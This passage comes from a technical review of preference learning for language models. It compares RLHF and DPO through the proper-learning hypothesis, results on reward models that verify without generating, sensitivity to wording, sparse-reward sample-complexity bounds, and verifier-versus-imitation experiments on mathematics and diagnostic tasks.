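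The 2025 version also describes improper learning as having to search a larger class, but Chan's definition allows the learner to leave the original class without requiring it. Being allowed to return more kinds of answer does not by itself increase the number of examples a learner needs. In the DNF case, the learner needs more examples because of the particular larger class used and because it does not favor the formulas in that class that correspond to three-term DNF.

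Finally, both kinds of learning assume a class that contains the target, and there may be no such class for human preferences. Swamy and colleagues note that when raters have different views, most can prefer answer A to B, most can prefer B to C, and most can prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce that pattern, because A would have to score higher than itself. In such cases, they propose replacing the reward model with a model that compares two answers directly instead of scoring each one.

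## Tests of the claim and the case against it

If the proper-learning hypothesis is right, the advantage of online training should depend on how much simpler the reward is than its soft-optimal policy. Swamy and colleagues tested this in four experiments with the Reddit summaries. They looked for signs that judging a summary is easier than writing one, changed the task in two ways that should remove this difference in difficulty, and varied the number of comparisons. The results fit the hypothesis, but most also fit other explanations. Razin and colleagues then challenged one of the arguments for the hypothesis.

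### Smaller reward models

If judging summaries is simple, a small network should judge them about as well as a large one. Swamy and colleagues trained global reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each picked the best of up to 25 summaries from a supervised policy with 1.4 or 6.9 billion parameters, and GPT-4o compared the picks with human-written summaries.

The size of the reward model made almost no difference to the quality of the summaries, but a larger policy wrote better ones. The smallest reward model had about a fifth as many parameters as the larger policy, yet it improved that policy's summaries nearly as much as a reward model of the policy's own size. The smaller policy likewise got no noticeable extra benefit from a reward model five times its size. Swamy and colleagues conclude that approximating the verifier takes a shallower circuit than approximating the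 generator.

This is their most direct evidence that the reward is simpler, but a shortage of data could produce the same result. All three reward models learned from the same 92,900 comparisons. If the size of that dataset or disagreement between raters limits accuracy, a larger network cannot learn more from it, however complicated people's preferences are. The smallest reward model still had 1.4 billion parameters, so the experiment does not show how small a reward model can be before selection gets worse.

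The candidates may also have been too similar for a better judge to help much. Swamy and colleagues sampled them at a temperature of 0.1, which raises each token's probability to the tenth power and rescales the results to add up to 1. The policy therefore chooses its most probable tokens more often. If only two tokens were possible, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, those would become 98.3% and 1.7%.

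The comparison of policies has a different weakness. The supervised policies had only learned to imitate human summaries, so the larger one's advantage shows how network size affects imitation, but the hypothesis is about policies that are optimal for people's preferences. In the main comparison, one epoch of offline DPO improved the smaller policy far more than doubling its size did. The smaller network could therefore represent a much better policy than it had learned by imitation.

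### Two-word summaries

A clearer prediction of the hypothesis is that online training should lose its advantage when answers are very short. If an answer is a single token, nothing comes after it, so the token's soft Q-value is its reward. A single softmax then turns the rewards into the policy, so neither the reward nor the policy should be harder to learn than the other.

Swamy and colleagues approximated this case by asking for two-word summaries and limiting answers to five tokens instead of 53. They had no human comparisons for this task, so GPT-4o wrote two summaries of each post and chose the better one. They used these pairs to run offline DPO and to train a global reward model, then ran a round of online DPO starting from the offline policy. GPT-4o also wrote the reference summaries for the final test and judged the results on 6,000 posts. The experiment used only the 1.4 billion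 parameter model.

| Training | Win rate, two-word summaries | Win rate, full summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.3 | 26.2 |
| Offline DPO | 21.9 | 49.7 |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO policy | 23.2 | 59.3 |

Online training raised the win rate of two-word summaries by 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 points for full summaries. With 6,000 posts, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the smaller gain may still be real. Low win rates do not explain why it is smaller, because the odds of winning, which are less sensitive to the starting level, also improved by only 8% for two-word summaries, compared with 47% for full summaries. A second epoch of offline training might have added as much as the online round, but Swamy and colleagues did not report one for this task.

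The result is what the hypothesis predicts, but shortening the answers left the reward model with less to choose from, as well as changing the relative complexity of the reward and the policy. If every token were a choice between two options with probabilities of 60% and 40%, then at a temperature of 0.1, about 15 of 25 samples of 53 tokens would differ from the most probable answer. With five tokens, only about two would. If all 25 samples are identical, the best and worst are the same text, and DPO learns nothing from the pair. Real choices are not all this uneven, and the first word of a two-word summary may have several plausible options. Still, the number of distinct candidates would need checking before the small gain could count as strong evidence.

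Two of the rival explanations also predict a smaller online advantage for two-token answers. Song and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to answers that the dataset does not cover. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token answers, a tiny fraction of the number of 53-token answers, so the same number of comparisons covers a far larger share of what the policy might write. The other explanation is that a policy learns most from its own answers. With fewer possible answers, the offline pairs are more likely to include ones the policy would have written itself.

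A more informative experiment would gradually lengthen the summaries, sample at a higher temperature, and report how well best-of-N works at each length. If the reward model could pick much better two-word summaries from a varied set, but training on its picks still brought no improvement, a lack of variety could not explain the result.

### Word overlap as the reward

Swamy and colleagues also tried to remove the gap by making the reward more complicated. They replaced the judgement of quality with ROUGE-L, a standard measure of how much a summary overlaps with a human-written reference summary. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily consecutively. Their version divides twice the length of this sequence by the total number of words in the two texts.

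Suppose the reference is "my landlord kept the deposit after I moved out". The summary "landlord refuses to return the deposit" shares three words with the reference, in the same order, so its score is 6/15, or 0.4. The summary "he moved and never got his money back" means much the same but shares only one word, so it scores 2/17, or 0.12.

Neither the policy nor the reward model has access to the reference. Swamy and colleagues argue that an exact verifier would therefore have to contain a table listing the reference for every post. Anyone with this table could get a perfect score by copying the right entry, so generation and verification should be about equally complicated.

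To build the training pairs, they drew 25 summaries of each post from the supervised policy and picked the best and worst by ROUGE-L. They trained a 1.4 billion parameter policy on these pairs offline, then ran a round of online DPO with a reward model trained on the same pairs. The ICLR version reports scores on held-out posts of 0.354 after offline DPO, 0.352 after the online round, and 0.358 after a second epoch of offline DPO in place of the online round. Online training added nothing, although the slight gain from more offline training suggests that the policy could still improve.

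A lack of variety among the samples is a less likely explanation here. The earlier experiment with GPT-4o's labels also used full-length summaries sampled from the supervised policy at the same temperature, yet a round of online DPO starting from the offline policy raised the win rate by 8.4 points.

But the reward model may have failed to learn the reward. A table of old references does not help with a new post, so the reward model has to predict which words a person would have used. If its predictions are poor, its rankings are mostly noise, and training on them will not help under any of the explanations. Swamy and colleagues do not report how often their reward model predicted the correct ROUGE-L ranking. They also give no ROUGE-L score for the supervised policy, so it is unclear how much the first epoch of offline training improved the score.

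Including the reference in the prompt would give a cleaner test. A network could then learn both to measure the overlap and to copy the reference. The hypothesis would still predict little advantage for online training, and a failure to learn the hidden references could no longer explain the result.

### Different amounts of data

If RLHF performs better because learning a verifier takes fewer comparisons, its advantage should disappear once there are enough comparisons to learn the policy directly. In the 2025 version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues reran offline and online DPO from the supervised policy on smaller and smaller fractions of the dataset. Online DPO stayed ahead by a roughly constant 10 to 12 points.

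This advantage of 10 to 12 points is much larger than the one in the main comparison, where the same two methods differed by about 6 points at both model sizes. The two experiments should agree when the whole dataset is used. The paper lists the same comparisons, summary length and training settings for both, but does not give the model size in the dataset experiment or explain the discrepancy. A larger policy is one possible explanation, since Swamy and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters for other experiments. The ICLR version omits the dataset experiment. The constant difference may still be informative, but 10 to 12 points is not a reliable estimate of the online advantage.

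A constant difference in win rate is compatible with a saving in data. If the win rate rises by 3 points each time the dataset doubles, for example, a method that needs a quarter as many comparisons will always be 6 points ahead. Swamy and colleagues also suggest that, with more data, the reward model may learn a more complicated reward that is still simpler than its soft-optimal policy. They conclude that the dataset is probably far too small to determine a good policy on its own.

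However, we would also expect a constant difference if online training helps for a reason unrelated to the amount of human data, such as the policy learning from its own answers. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would need to test whether the advantage shrinks when comparisons are plentiful. An artificial judge could supply millions of comparisons cheaply enough to try this.

### A verifier that cannot generate

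Swamy and colleagues also cite the better predictions of their global reward models as support for the claim. They argue that a local reward model must learn "a fundamentally more complex object (equivalent to a generator)". Razin and colleagues examine this type of explanation and prove that a local reward model can verify answers perfectly even if its policy almost never produces a correct one.

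Their Theorem 1 concerns tasks in which every answer is either correct or incorrect. They call a reward model a verifier with margin δ if it scores every correct answer at least δ higher than every incorrect answer to the same prompt. They consider the local reward used by DPO, β · log(π/π_ref), and construct a policy π that makes it a verifier:

- multiply the reference policy's probability for each correct answer by exp(δ/β);
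- leave the probability of each incorrect answer unchanged;
- divide all the probabilities by their sum.

The division changes the score of every answer to a prompt by the same amount, so correct answers score exactly δ higher than incorrect ones. The sum is greater than 1, so the total probability of a correct answer grows by less than a factor of exp(δ/β).

If δ equals β, this factor is e, or about 2.7. If the reference policy answers correctly one time in a billion, the new policy does so fewer than three times in a billion. In practice, the new policy will never write a correct answer, even though it ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one.

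Razin and colleagues extend this to problems of increasing size. They call a policy an efficient generator if its chance of a correct answer falls no faster than the inverse of some polynomial in the prompt's length, so that a reasonable number of attempts will usually succeed. Multiplying that chance by a constant cannot make an inefficient generator efficient. For example, a random ordering of 20 vertices traces a particular Hamiltonian cycle with probability 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. If that is the graph's only Hamiltonian cycle, the construction raises the chance of success to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

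The factor stays constant as the problem grows, but it can be very large. Swamy and colleagues used β = 0.05 for DPO. If people choose the correct answer 73% of the time, the margin is 1, and at that β the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million. The policy that started with one correct answer in a billion would then be right about a third of the time. A policy needs only a tiny margin to rank answers perfectly, but to match people's stated preferences it may also need to be able to generate correct answers.

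The construction is also the soft-optimal policy for a reward of δ for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. RLHF with a perfect global verifier, the same margin and the same β would therefore have the same optimal policy, which is just as unlikely to write a correct answer. The theorem shows that the ability to judge answers and the ability to write them can differ within a single policy, but it does not show that DPO is better than RLHF.

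Razin and colleagues prove that such a policy exists, but not that a network can represent it or that training will find it. Computing its exact token probabilities could require knowing how many ways of continuing an unfinished answer are correct. But a local reward model can avoid this, because comparisons of finished answers do not determine which token gets the credit.

For example, suppose answers in the three-token language end with a stop marker. The reference policy chooses each of the three tokens by a fair coin toss, then writes the marker with probability 0.9. A trained policy could choose the tokens the same way but write the marker with probability 0.9 after a good answer and 0.225 after a bad one. At β = 1, its local reward is 0 for good answers and −ln 4 for bad ones. These rewards give the correct probability, 80%, that people will choose a good answer over a bad one. But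 the policy's first three tokens form a good answer only 37.5% of the time, as they did before training.

This policy needs no planning, since it checks the answer only once it is complete. The argument that a local reward model contains a Q-function, and so must learn the results of planning, is therefore too strong. The reward model's logits define a Q-function for some reward, but that reward may also be high for strange answers that never appeared in a comparison. In the example, the policy usually keeps writing after a bad answer, and no comparison has tested whether people would like what comes next.

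### The Hamiltonian cycle experiment

Razin and colleagues then checked whether real training produces verifiers of this kind. Each prompt described a graph with at least one Hamiltonian cycle. It was paired with two answers, both orderings of the graph's vertices, and only the preferred answer formed such a cycle. They trained global and local reward models from Pythia-1B, a language model from the family that Swamy and colleagues used, and averaged the results over three runs.

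| | Global reward model | Local reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles generated | cannot generate | 0 |

The local reward models were slightly more accurate than the global ones, yet their policies generated no correct cycles for any graph in the training or test sets. If local reward models were inaccurate because they have to learn generation, this task should have severely reduced their accuracy.

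The experiment also illustrates a generation-verification gap in data, because the same comparisons were enough to learn an almost perfect verifier but not a policy that could find even one cycle. Swamy and colleagues recommend learning the verifier first in this situation. Razin and colleagues did not train a policy against their global reward model, so it is unclear whether RLHF would have done better. It might have failed too, because a policy that never writes a correct cycle gives the reward model none to reward. Higher scores for nearly correct answers could help, but the training pairs do not guarantee such scores.

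### Sensitivity to wording

Razin and colleagues propose that local reward models are often less accurate because they rely too much on the particular tokens in an answer. Their explanation starts from the hidden representation, the list of numbers that a network computes from a text before its last layer. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. A global reward model computes its score by multiplying each number in the representation by a weight and adding the results.

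If the rest of the network stays fixed, one training step on a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ changes the global score of another answer y by

change in r(y) = η · g · h(y) · [h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)]

Here h is the hidden representation, the dot before the bracket means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, η is the learning rate, and g is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the training pair incorrectly. The score of y rises if its representation is more aligned with that of the preferred answer than with that of the rejected one, and the words affect the score only through these representations.

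Suppose each representation has two numbers, with "yes" at (1, 0) and "no" at (−1, 0), and people prefer "yes". The bracket is then (2, 0). If "certainly" is at (0.8, 0.3) and "never" is at (−0.7, 0.2), then "certainly" gains 1.6 and "never" loses 1.4, in units of η · g. The global reward model now scores "certainly" above "never", although neither word appeared in a comparison.

A local reward model has a separate set of weights for each token in the vocabulary. In this example, training changes the weights for "yes" and "no" but not those for "certainly" and "never", so the model still gives the two new words equal scores. Razin and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the representations are fixed and every answer is one token long (Theorem 2). The local reward model can fit all its training pairs, but its accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at 50%, the same as guessing.

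With longer answers, training can move scores in the wrong direction. The probabilities of all the tokens that could appear at a given point in a text sum to one, so making one token more probable can make its synonyms less probable.

Razin and colleagues produced this reversal in a simple experiment. Their prompts asked a language model whether it agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed, which they always marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. They trained global and local reward models from four language models on these answers, then tested them on paraphrases. The global models ranked every paraphrase correctly. The local models had ranked the original answers perfectly, but they ranked the paraphrases correctly only about 2% of the time, almost always scoring disagreement above agreement.

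Eight fixed answers make an unusually narrow training set, so Razin and colleagues also trained reward models from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used two public datasets, UltraFeedback, which contains comparisons of chatbot answers, and RewardMATH, which contains mathematics. For UltraFeedback, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test answers and translate them into French and Spanish. The table gives the average percentage of pairs that each type of reward model ranked correctly.

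| Training data | Test data | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Global reward models were more accurate than local ones on paraphrases and translations, but the chat results do not show that they were less sensitive to the change. Their accuracy fell by 8.7 points, while the local models, which were already less accurate on the original answers, lost 4.4 points. Razin and colleagues reply that ordinary test answers also count as a change of wording, since they resemble the training answers in meaning but not in words. This may be right, but almost any new answer in a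 familiar domain would then count too, which makes the explanation harder to test.

The mathematics results are more striking. The accuracy of local reward models fell from 97.2% to near chance on problems from another benchmark. Razin and colleagues classify this too as a change of wording, but the two benchmarks may also differ in other ways.

When the domain changed from chat to mathematics and code, local reward models did better by almost 10 points. This result counts against any claim that global reward models always generalise better, and Razin and colleagues do not explain it. In RLHF, however, the prompts usually stay in the same domain while the wording of the policy's answers changes, so the global model's advantage on new wording is probably more relevant than its disadvantage in new domains.

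Razin and colleagues also tested two other differences between the reward models. A local reward model uses the representations of every partial answer, while a global one uses only the last representation. The local model also scores answers relative to a reference policy. Changing either feature did not remove the difference in accuracy. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, removing the reference accounted for most of the difference, but they measured likelihood instead of accuracy, so both findings can be true.

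The global reward models also separated answers by larger margins, which can make reinforcement learning easier. The larger margins cannot explain the online advantage in Swamy and colleagues' experiments, because online DPO used only the ranking of the summaries, not the margins between them.

### Consequences for the proper-learning hypothesis

Theorem 1 and the Hamiltonian cycle experiment refute the claim that local reward models are less accurate because they have to learn to generate. These models can learn to verify without learning to generate, even on a task where generation is extremely hard. The lower accuracy of local reward models is therefore no longer good evidence for Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis.

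The claim about a narrowed search still stands, because it is about which policy each method returns. A DPO policy may rank answers well and still generate bad ones. Under the proper-learning hypothesis, this can happen because many policies fit the comparisons, but only some of them are optimal for a simple reward. Razin and colleagues accept that generation-verification gaps may contribute to the performance difference between DPO and RLHF.

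They also suggest that sensitivity to wording may contribute. Offline DPO would then teach a policy to favour the words in the preferred answers. A global reward model would instead give high scores to answers with the same qualities in the policy's own words, and online training would reinforce those answers. This could happen even if good answers were easy to generate.

Sensitivity to wording also fits the ROUGE-L result. That reward depends only on which words a summary uses and their order, so a global reward model gains little from recognising that two phrases mean the same thing. The two-word result is harder to interpret. Theorem 2 shows that global and local reward models can differ greatly when answers are one token long, a case where Swamy and colleagues expect no online advantage. But the theorem applies only to words that did not appear in any training comparison, and with 92,900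 training pairs, most words in the test summaries probably did.

The two explanations partly overlap because, in the simplified setting of Theorem 2, a global reward model searches a much smaller class of models than a local one, as in the older arguments for learning a reward first. With representations of 2,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the global model learns 2,000 weights and the local one learns 100 million. But this difference comes from how each model computes its score, and it would be just as large on a task where producing a good answer was no harder than recognising one.

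An experiment in a maze could distinguish the two explanations, because the four moves have no synonyms, but neither group ran one. If sensitivity to wording causes the online advantage, offline DPO should do about as well as RLHF in the maze if both are trained on the same comparisons of finished walks. If the advantage comes from searching only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, RLHF should still need far fewer comparisons than DPO.

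## How much data a verifier saves, in theory and on reasoning tasks

Swamy and colleagues argue that RLHF needs fewer comparisons than DPO, but they do not calculate how many fewer. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the saving for an artificial task whose reward is simple in a precise sense. On mathematics and similar tasks, where a program can check the answer, the usual alternative to a verifier is to imitate correct solutions, and the measured benefit of using a verifier instead ranges from a sixfold saving in data to almost nothing.

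### Rewards that depend on few features

Suppose a network represents each answer as d numbers, called features, and the true reward is a weighted sum of them with only k nonzero weights. Statisticians call such a reward sparse. For example, people who compare summaries might care about accuracy and coverage and ignore hundreds of other features.

Shi and colleagues measure how well a model has learned the reward from n comparisons. For each pair in the dataset, they take the true difference in reward between the two answers, subtract the model's estimate of it, and square the result. The error is the average over all pairs. In their task, DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model can reach an error of order

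k · ln d / n

The logarithm appears for the same reason as in the finite-class bound. There are at most d^k ways to choose k features out of d, and ln(d^k) = k · ln d.

DPO therefore needs about d / (k · ln d) times as many comparisons to reach a given error, ignoring constants. With 1,000 features, that is about 3 times as many if 50 of them matter and 29 times as many if only 5 do.

Shi and colleagues argue that real rewards are sparse, citing an experiment by Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) in which a good reward model could use as few as 4.2 to 7.5% of a network's features. With 1,000 features, that is 42 to 75 features, and the data saving is a factor of 1.9 to 3.4. At the same percentages, a network with 4,096 features would save a factor of 1.6 to 2.9, because the saving shrinks as the logarithm of the number of features grows. Factors this small could disappear once the unknown constants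 are included. The percentages also come from a reward model with frozen features, whereas developers usually train the whole network.

### Why the policy's weights are not sparse

In the artificial task, an answer has two tokens. The reward is a sparse weighted sum of the first token's features plus a simple term for the second token. A policy generates the first token before the second, so its weights must represent the soft Q-function, which adds the value of the likely continuations to the immediate reward. That value can depend on every feature of the first token.

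Suppose there are four features. The reward for the first token weights them (1, 0, 0, 0), and the value of what follows weights them (0.3, −0.2, 0.5, 0.1). The best policy's weights are the sum, (1.3, −0.2, 0.5, 0.1). A learner that looks for sparse weights can exploit the zeros in the reward's weights but gets no such help with the policy's, which have no zeros. If the policy chose the whole answer in one step, the reward and the policy would have the same best weights, and Shi and colleagues find no difference in the data required. This agrees with Swamy and colleagues' prediction that RLHF has no advantage when answers are a single token long.

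The example is highly contrived, as its designers acknowledge. They chose the features of the second token to make the continuation value dense, gave both learners the correct weights for the second token, and used a dataset in which every answer repeats one token. The proof does not extend directly to three or more tokens, although they argue that the intuition does.

The lower bound for DPO also depends on whether the learner uses the dense weights, which are built into the features of the second token. The reward model benefits from them because it uses those features. A DPO learner could subtract the dense weights from its own and look for a sparse remainder, which would give it the same error as the reward model. Shi and colleagues state the bound for any estimator, but it takes the worst case over all possible dense weights, so it can apply only to estimators that do not get those weights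 from the features. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the comparisons contain enough information for either method. However, the obvious way of favouring simple weights helps only the reward model.

### The computation that the saving requires

A learner can reach an error of order k · ln d / n by considering only reward models that use at most k features. A brute-force search would have to try every set of k features, and there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 out of 1,000. The usual shortcut is to penalise the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero. This is fast, but Shi and colleagues can guarantee only that its error is of order √(k · ln d / n).

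That guarantee is too weak to establish an advantage over DPO. The lower bound for DPO requires n to be at least of order d², or a million comparisons for 1,000 features, about eleven times as many as Swamy and colleagues used. With a million comparisons and k = 50, the orders of magnitude are:

| Method | Order of the error |
|---|---|
| Reward model with at most k features | 0.00035 |
| DPO | 0.001 |
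| Reward model with the fast penalty | at most 0.019 |

The theorem proves a saving only for the slow method, though the fast one may do much better than its guarantee. The same trade-off between data and computation arose with logical formulas.

Improving the reward estimate by some factor also does not improve the policy by the same factor. Shi and colleagues bound how far each method's policy falls short of the best one, counting both reward and the KL penalty. The shortfall is at least of order d²/n for DPO and at most of order √(k · d · ln d / n) for RLHF with the slow estimator. At a million comparisons, DPO's bound is 1.7 times RLHF's for k = 50 and 5.4 times for k = 5. DPO's bound falls faster as n grows, and for k = 50 the two meet at about 2.9 million comparisons, after which the theorem no longer shows an advantage for RLHF.

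### When a class of models is too weak

With unlimited comparisons these savings would not matter, but the two methods could still differ if one of the networks could not represent what it had to learn. The earlier equivalence theorems exclude this possibility. Shi and colleagues work through it for standard RLHF and offline DPO, assuming exact optimisation:

| | Reward models include the true reward | Reward models do not include it |
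|---|---|---|
| **Policies include the optimal one** | Both are optimal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policies do not include it** | RLHF is at least as good | They tie if the two classes match; otherwise either can win |

The proofs use examples with three possible answers to show that one method is sometimes strictly better. Suppose answers A and B each have a reward of 12, C has a reward of 0, β is 1, and the reference policy chooses each answer a third of the time. The trained policy's log probability for C must be the average of those for A and B, so it cannot favour both good answers over C. Its log probabilities for A and B can also differ by at most 4.

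RLHF learns the correct reward and then finds the best policy available. That policy strongly favours one of the good answers, say A, and produces C only 12% of the time. DPO fits the policy that best predicts the comparisons. People like A and B equally, so this policy gives them the same probability, and the restriction then forces C to have that probability too. DPO therefore leaves the reference policy unchanged, which produces C a third of the time.

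Now suppose the policy is unrestricted, but the reward model must give C the average of A's and B's scores. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, so RLHF leaves the reference policy unchanged. DPO finds the true optimum, a policy that outputs C about three times in a million.

If both models have the same restriction, RLHF and DPO fit the same function and return the same policy. Online DPO can then beat both if it receives true preferences for fresh answers. With rewards of 24, 12 and 0 for answers A, B and C, offline DPO writes the best answer 59% of the time and online DPO 87%. When no available policy can fit every comparison, fresh answers change which errors matter most.

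It is unclear which of these cases describes a real language model. Developers have used reward models much smaller than the policy. OpenAI's InstructGPT, for example, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a policy with 175 billion. A reward model that was too weak would favour DPO. Shi and colleagues reply that a policy has to represent the more complicated Q-function, so it is more likely to be inadequate than a reward model of the same size. They attribute DPO's better results than PPO in the original DPO paper to a relatively weak reward model.

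An inadequate policy class is also a different explanation from the proper-learning hypothesis, although both involve rewards that are simpler than policies. The hypothesis attributes DPO's disadvantage to too few comparisons, whereas an inadequate policy class would limit DPO however much data there was. An inadequate policy class also fits Swamy and colleagues' main result poorly, because they measured an advantage of online DPO over offline DPO. Shi and colleagues give an example in which an inadequate policy class makes both methods fail in exactly the same way, even though online DPO receives true preferences for fresh answers.

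### Small experiments with both theories

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2-large, a language model with 774 million parameters. They used a separate model that scores harmlessness in place of people's true preferences. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer.

RLHF did better than online DPO with the true reward and a weakened policy, but worse with a weakened reward model and a fully trained policy. It also did worse when both were weak, which the paper attributes to the reward model being the weaker of the two. These results agree with the table, but they mostly confirm that weakening one component hurts the method that relies on it. They do not show whether an ordinary reward model or policy is too weak.

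Shi and colleagues' experiment on data bears more directly on how much a verifier saves. They trained DPO policies and global reward models on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset in which people judge which of two answers is better and which is safer. Every model reached at least 85% accuracy on its training data. As the number of comparisons fell, the reward models did better than the DPO policies' local rewards on both kinds of judgement.

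Swamy and colleagues would expect this result, but so would Razin and colleagues, because a local reward model that relies on particular words should degrade most when it has seen few of them. Shi and colleagues did not measure whether the learned reward was sparse, so their experiment supports a saving in data but does not identify its cause.

### Scores compared with demonstrations

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares learning from a verifier with learning from demonstrations. One learner imitates n correct solutions from an expert whose behaviour is not too far from the base model's. The other learns from n solutions written by the base model, each with a score, and never sees the expert's solutions. RLHF and DPO both learn from the same comparisons, but scores and demonstrations contain different information,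 so the data processing inequality gives no reason to expect these two learners to perform equally well.

A solution can have up to H tokens, and it earns one point for every token from the moment it reaches the right answer. If H is 1,000, a solution that reaches the answer after 300 tokens scores about 700, and one that never reaches it scores 0. The reward therefore favours speed as well as correctness.

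Under conditions on the base model, Setlur and colleagues prove that any imitator can fall short of the expert by order H/√n. A simple method that trains a verifier on the scores and then optimises the policy against it falls short by at most order H/n. Ignoring constants, these shortfalls are 32 points and 1 point when H and n are both 1,024, and 64 points and 1 point when both are 4,096. At a fixed budget, cutting the shortfall to a tenth takes a hundred times as many demonstrations for the imitator and ten times as many scores for the learner with a verifier.

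To see where the square root comes from, suppose an expert solves a problem quickly half the time, scoring 900 points, and slowly the other half, scoring 100. In 100 demonstrations, the observed share of quick solutions has a standard error of 5 percentage points. An imitator that underestimates the share by 5 points averages 40 points less per problem than the expert, and halving that error takes four times as many demonstrations. A learner with access to the scores can learn that quick solutions are better, so it does not need to reproduce the expert's mixture.

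The verifier's faster rate is the one the finite-class bound gives when labels are exact. The theorem therefore applies most naturally to mathematics and code, where a program assigns the scores, and does not carry over directly to reward models trained on people's inconsistent choices.

### What the base model must already do

The first condition is heterogeneity. Setlur and colleagues define it in terms of reward alone, although they informally describe it as variation in the length and style of correct solutions. At each step, they measure the variance in expected score across choices of the next token, and they sum these variances over the whole solution. A mixture of fast and slow solutions adds a great deal to this sum, while different phrasings of an equally fast solution add nothing. The H/√n rate applies when the standard deviation, which is the square root of the sum, is of order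 H.

The second condition, anti-concentration, requires the base model to have a reasonable chance of scoring well above its own average on every problem. Suppose it solves a problem 30% of the time, scoring 700 points when it does and 0 when it doesn't. Its average is 210 points and its standard deviation is 321. In one of the settings that Setlur and colleagues use, a sample must beat the average by 0.71 standard deviations, which here means scoring at least 437 points. Every correct solution does so, and the chance is therefore 30%. If the model solved the problem one time in a million, the chance would be one in a million. The verifier's guarantee weakens in inverse proportion to this chance, so in that case the guarantee would be useless. The condition also fails in Razin and colleagues' Hamiltonian cycle experiment, where the policies never wrote a correct cycle for a verifier to pick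 out.

Neither condition requires checking to be easier than producing, and Setlur and colleagues say they do not assume a verifier is easier to learn than a generator. A verifier may therefore beat imitation because it identifies which of the model's own solutions are good, even on a task with no generation-verification gap in data. Beating imitation is thus weaker evidence for the proper-learning hypothesis than it might seem.

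### The saving on mathematics problems

Setlur and colleagues tested the theory on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, using 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama. They trained a verifier to predict whether a solution was correct and used it for best-of-N. For imitation, they trained the model to write sequences made of a random number of wrong solutions followed by a correct one, to teach it to keep revising its work.

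Best-of-N used its token budget about eight times as efficiently as imitation and its training data about six times as efficiently. The advantage grew as the budget and the data increased together, as the theorem predicts. However, the artificial demonstrations used for imitation taught the model to write wrong solutions before the right one, which wastes tokens, so better demonstrations might narrow the difference. With the same token budget, Best-of-N also beat s1, a model trained to imitate the reasoning of Google's Gemini Thinking. This makes it less likely that the artificial demonstrations explain the whole result.

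When Setlur and colleagues grouped the MATH problems by heterogeneity, supervised fine-tuning did better than best-of-N in the group where the base model's scores varied least. Best-of-N did better where the scores varied most, and most problems were towards that end. Supervised fine-tuning also did better at low heterogeneity in a toy task where the model had to write a hidden sequence of five tokens. The verifier had become less accurate in that case, though, so low heterogeneity may not be the only reason.

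They also estimated the second condition. With the 0.71 threshold, about a quarter of correct solutions scored high enough. The chance of a sufficiently good sample is therefore about 10% for a problem the model solves 40% of the time, and about 1% for one it solves 4% of the time. The verifier's guarantee is ten times weaker for the harder problem, where a developer would probably most want improvement.

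### When demonstrations leave little to add

Developers often train on demonstrations first and use a verifier afterwards, so the practical question is how much the verifier adds. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this on 1,877 synthetic problems about failures in training runs. The model reads a faulty configuration and log excerpts, then identifies the fault, calculates some quantities and corrects the settings. A program gives credit for each correct part.

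They trained the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,200 perfect answers from the program that generated the problems. They then used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table gives average scores out of 1 on difficult problems and on problems with unfamiliar wording and variations.

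| Training | Difficult problems | Unfamiliar variations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| Demonstrations | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| Demonstrations, then GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |
| GRPO only | 0.325 | 0.370 |

On the difficult problem types that Sagtani and Garg had chosen in advance for their main test, GRPO added 0.22 points out of 100 to the score reached with demonstrations. The 95% confidence interval was −0.06 to 0.51, so the true effect could be zero. On unfamiliar variations, GRPO added 0.33 points (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.68).

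The model trained on demonstrations still had room to improve, as it was 17 points short of a perfect score on the difficult problems. Sagtani and Garg suggest that its remaining errors were too consistent for GRPO to correct. On 95 of the 160 difficult problems it had not fully solved, three separate answers received the same score. If all eight answers in a training group score 0.75, none is better than the average, so the group gives GRPO no training signal. Sagtani and Garg present this explanation as a hypothesis and propose testing it on problems where the remaining errors are random.

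The hypothesis fits Setlur and colleagues' second condition, because a model that makes the same mistake every time cannot beat its own average. Their first condition also helps explain why imitation worked so well. Each problem had a short, structured answer and the demonstrations were always right, so they contained little of the variation between fast and slow solutions that makes an expert hard to copy. A demonstration also supplied every correct value at once, while a score showed only how much of the model's answer was right.

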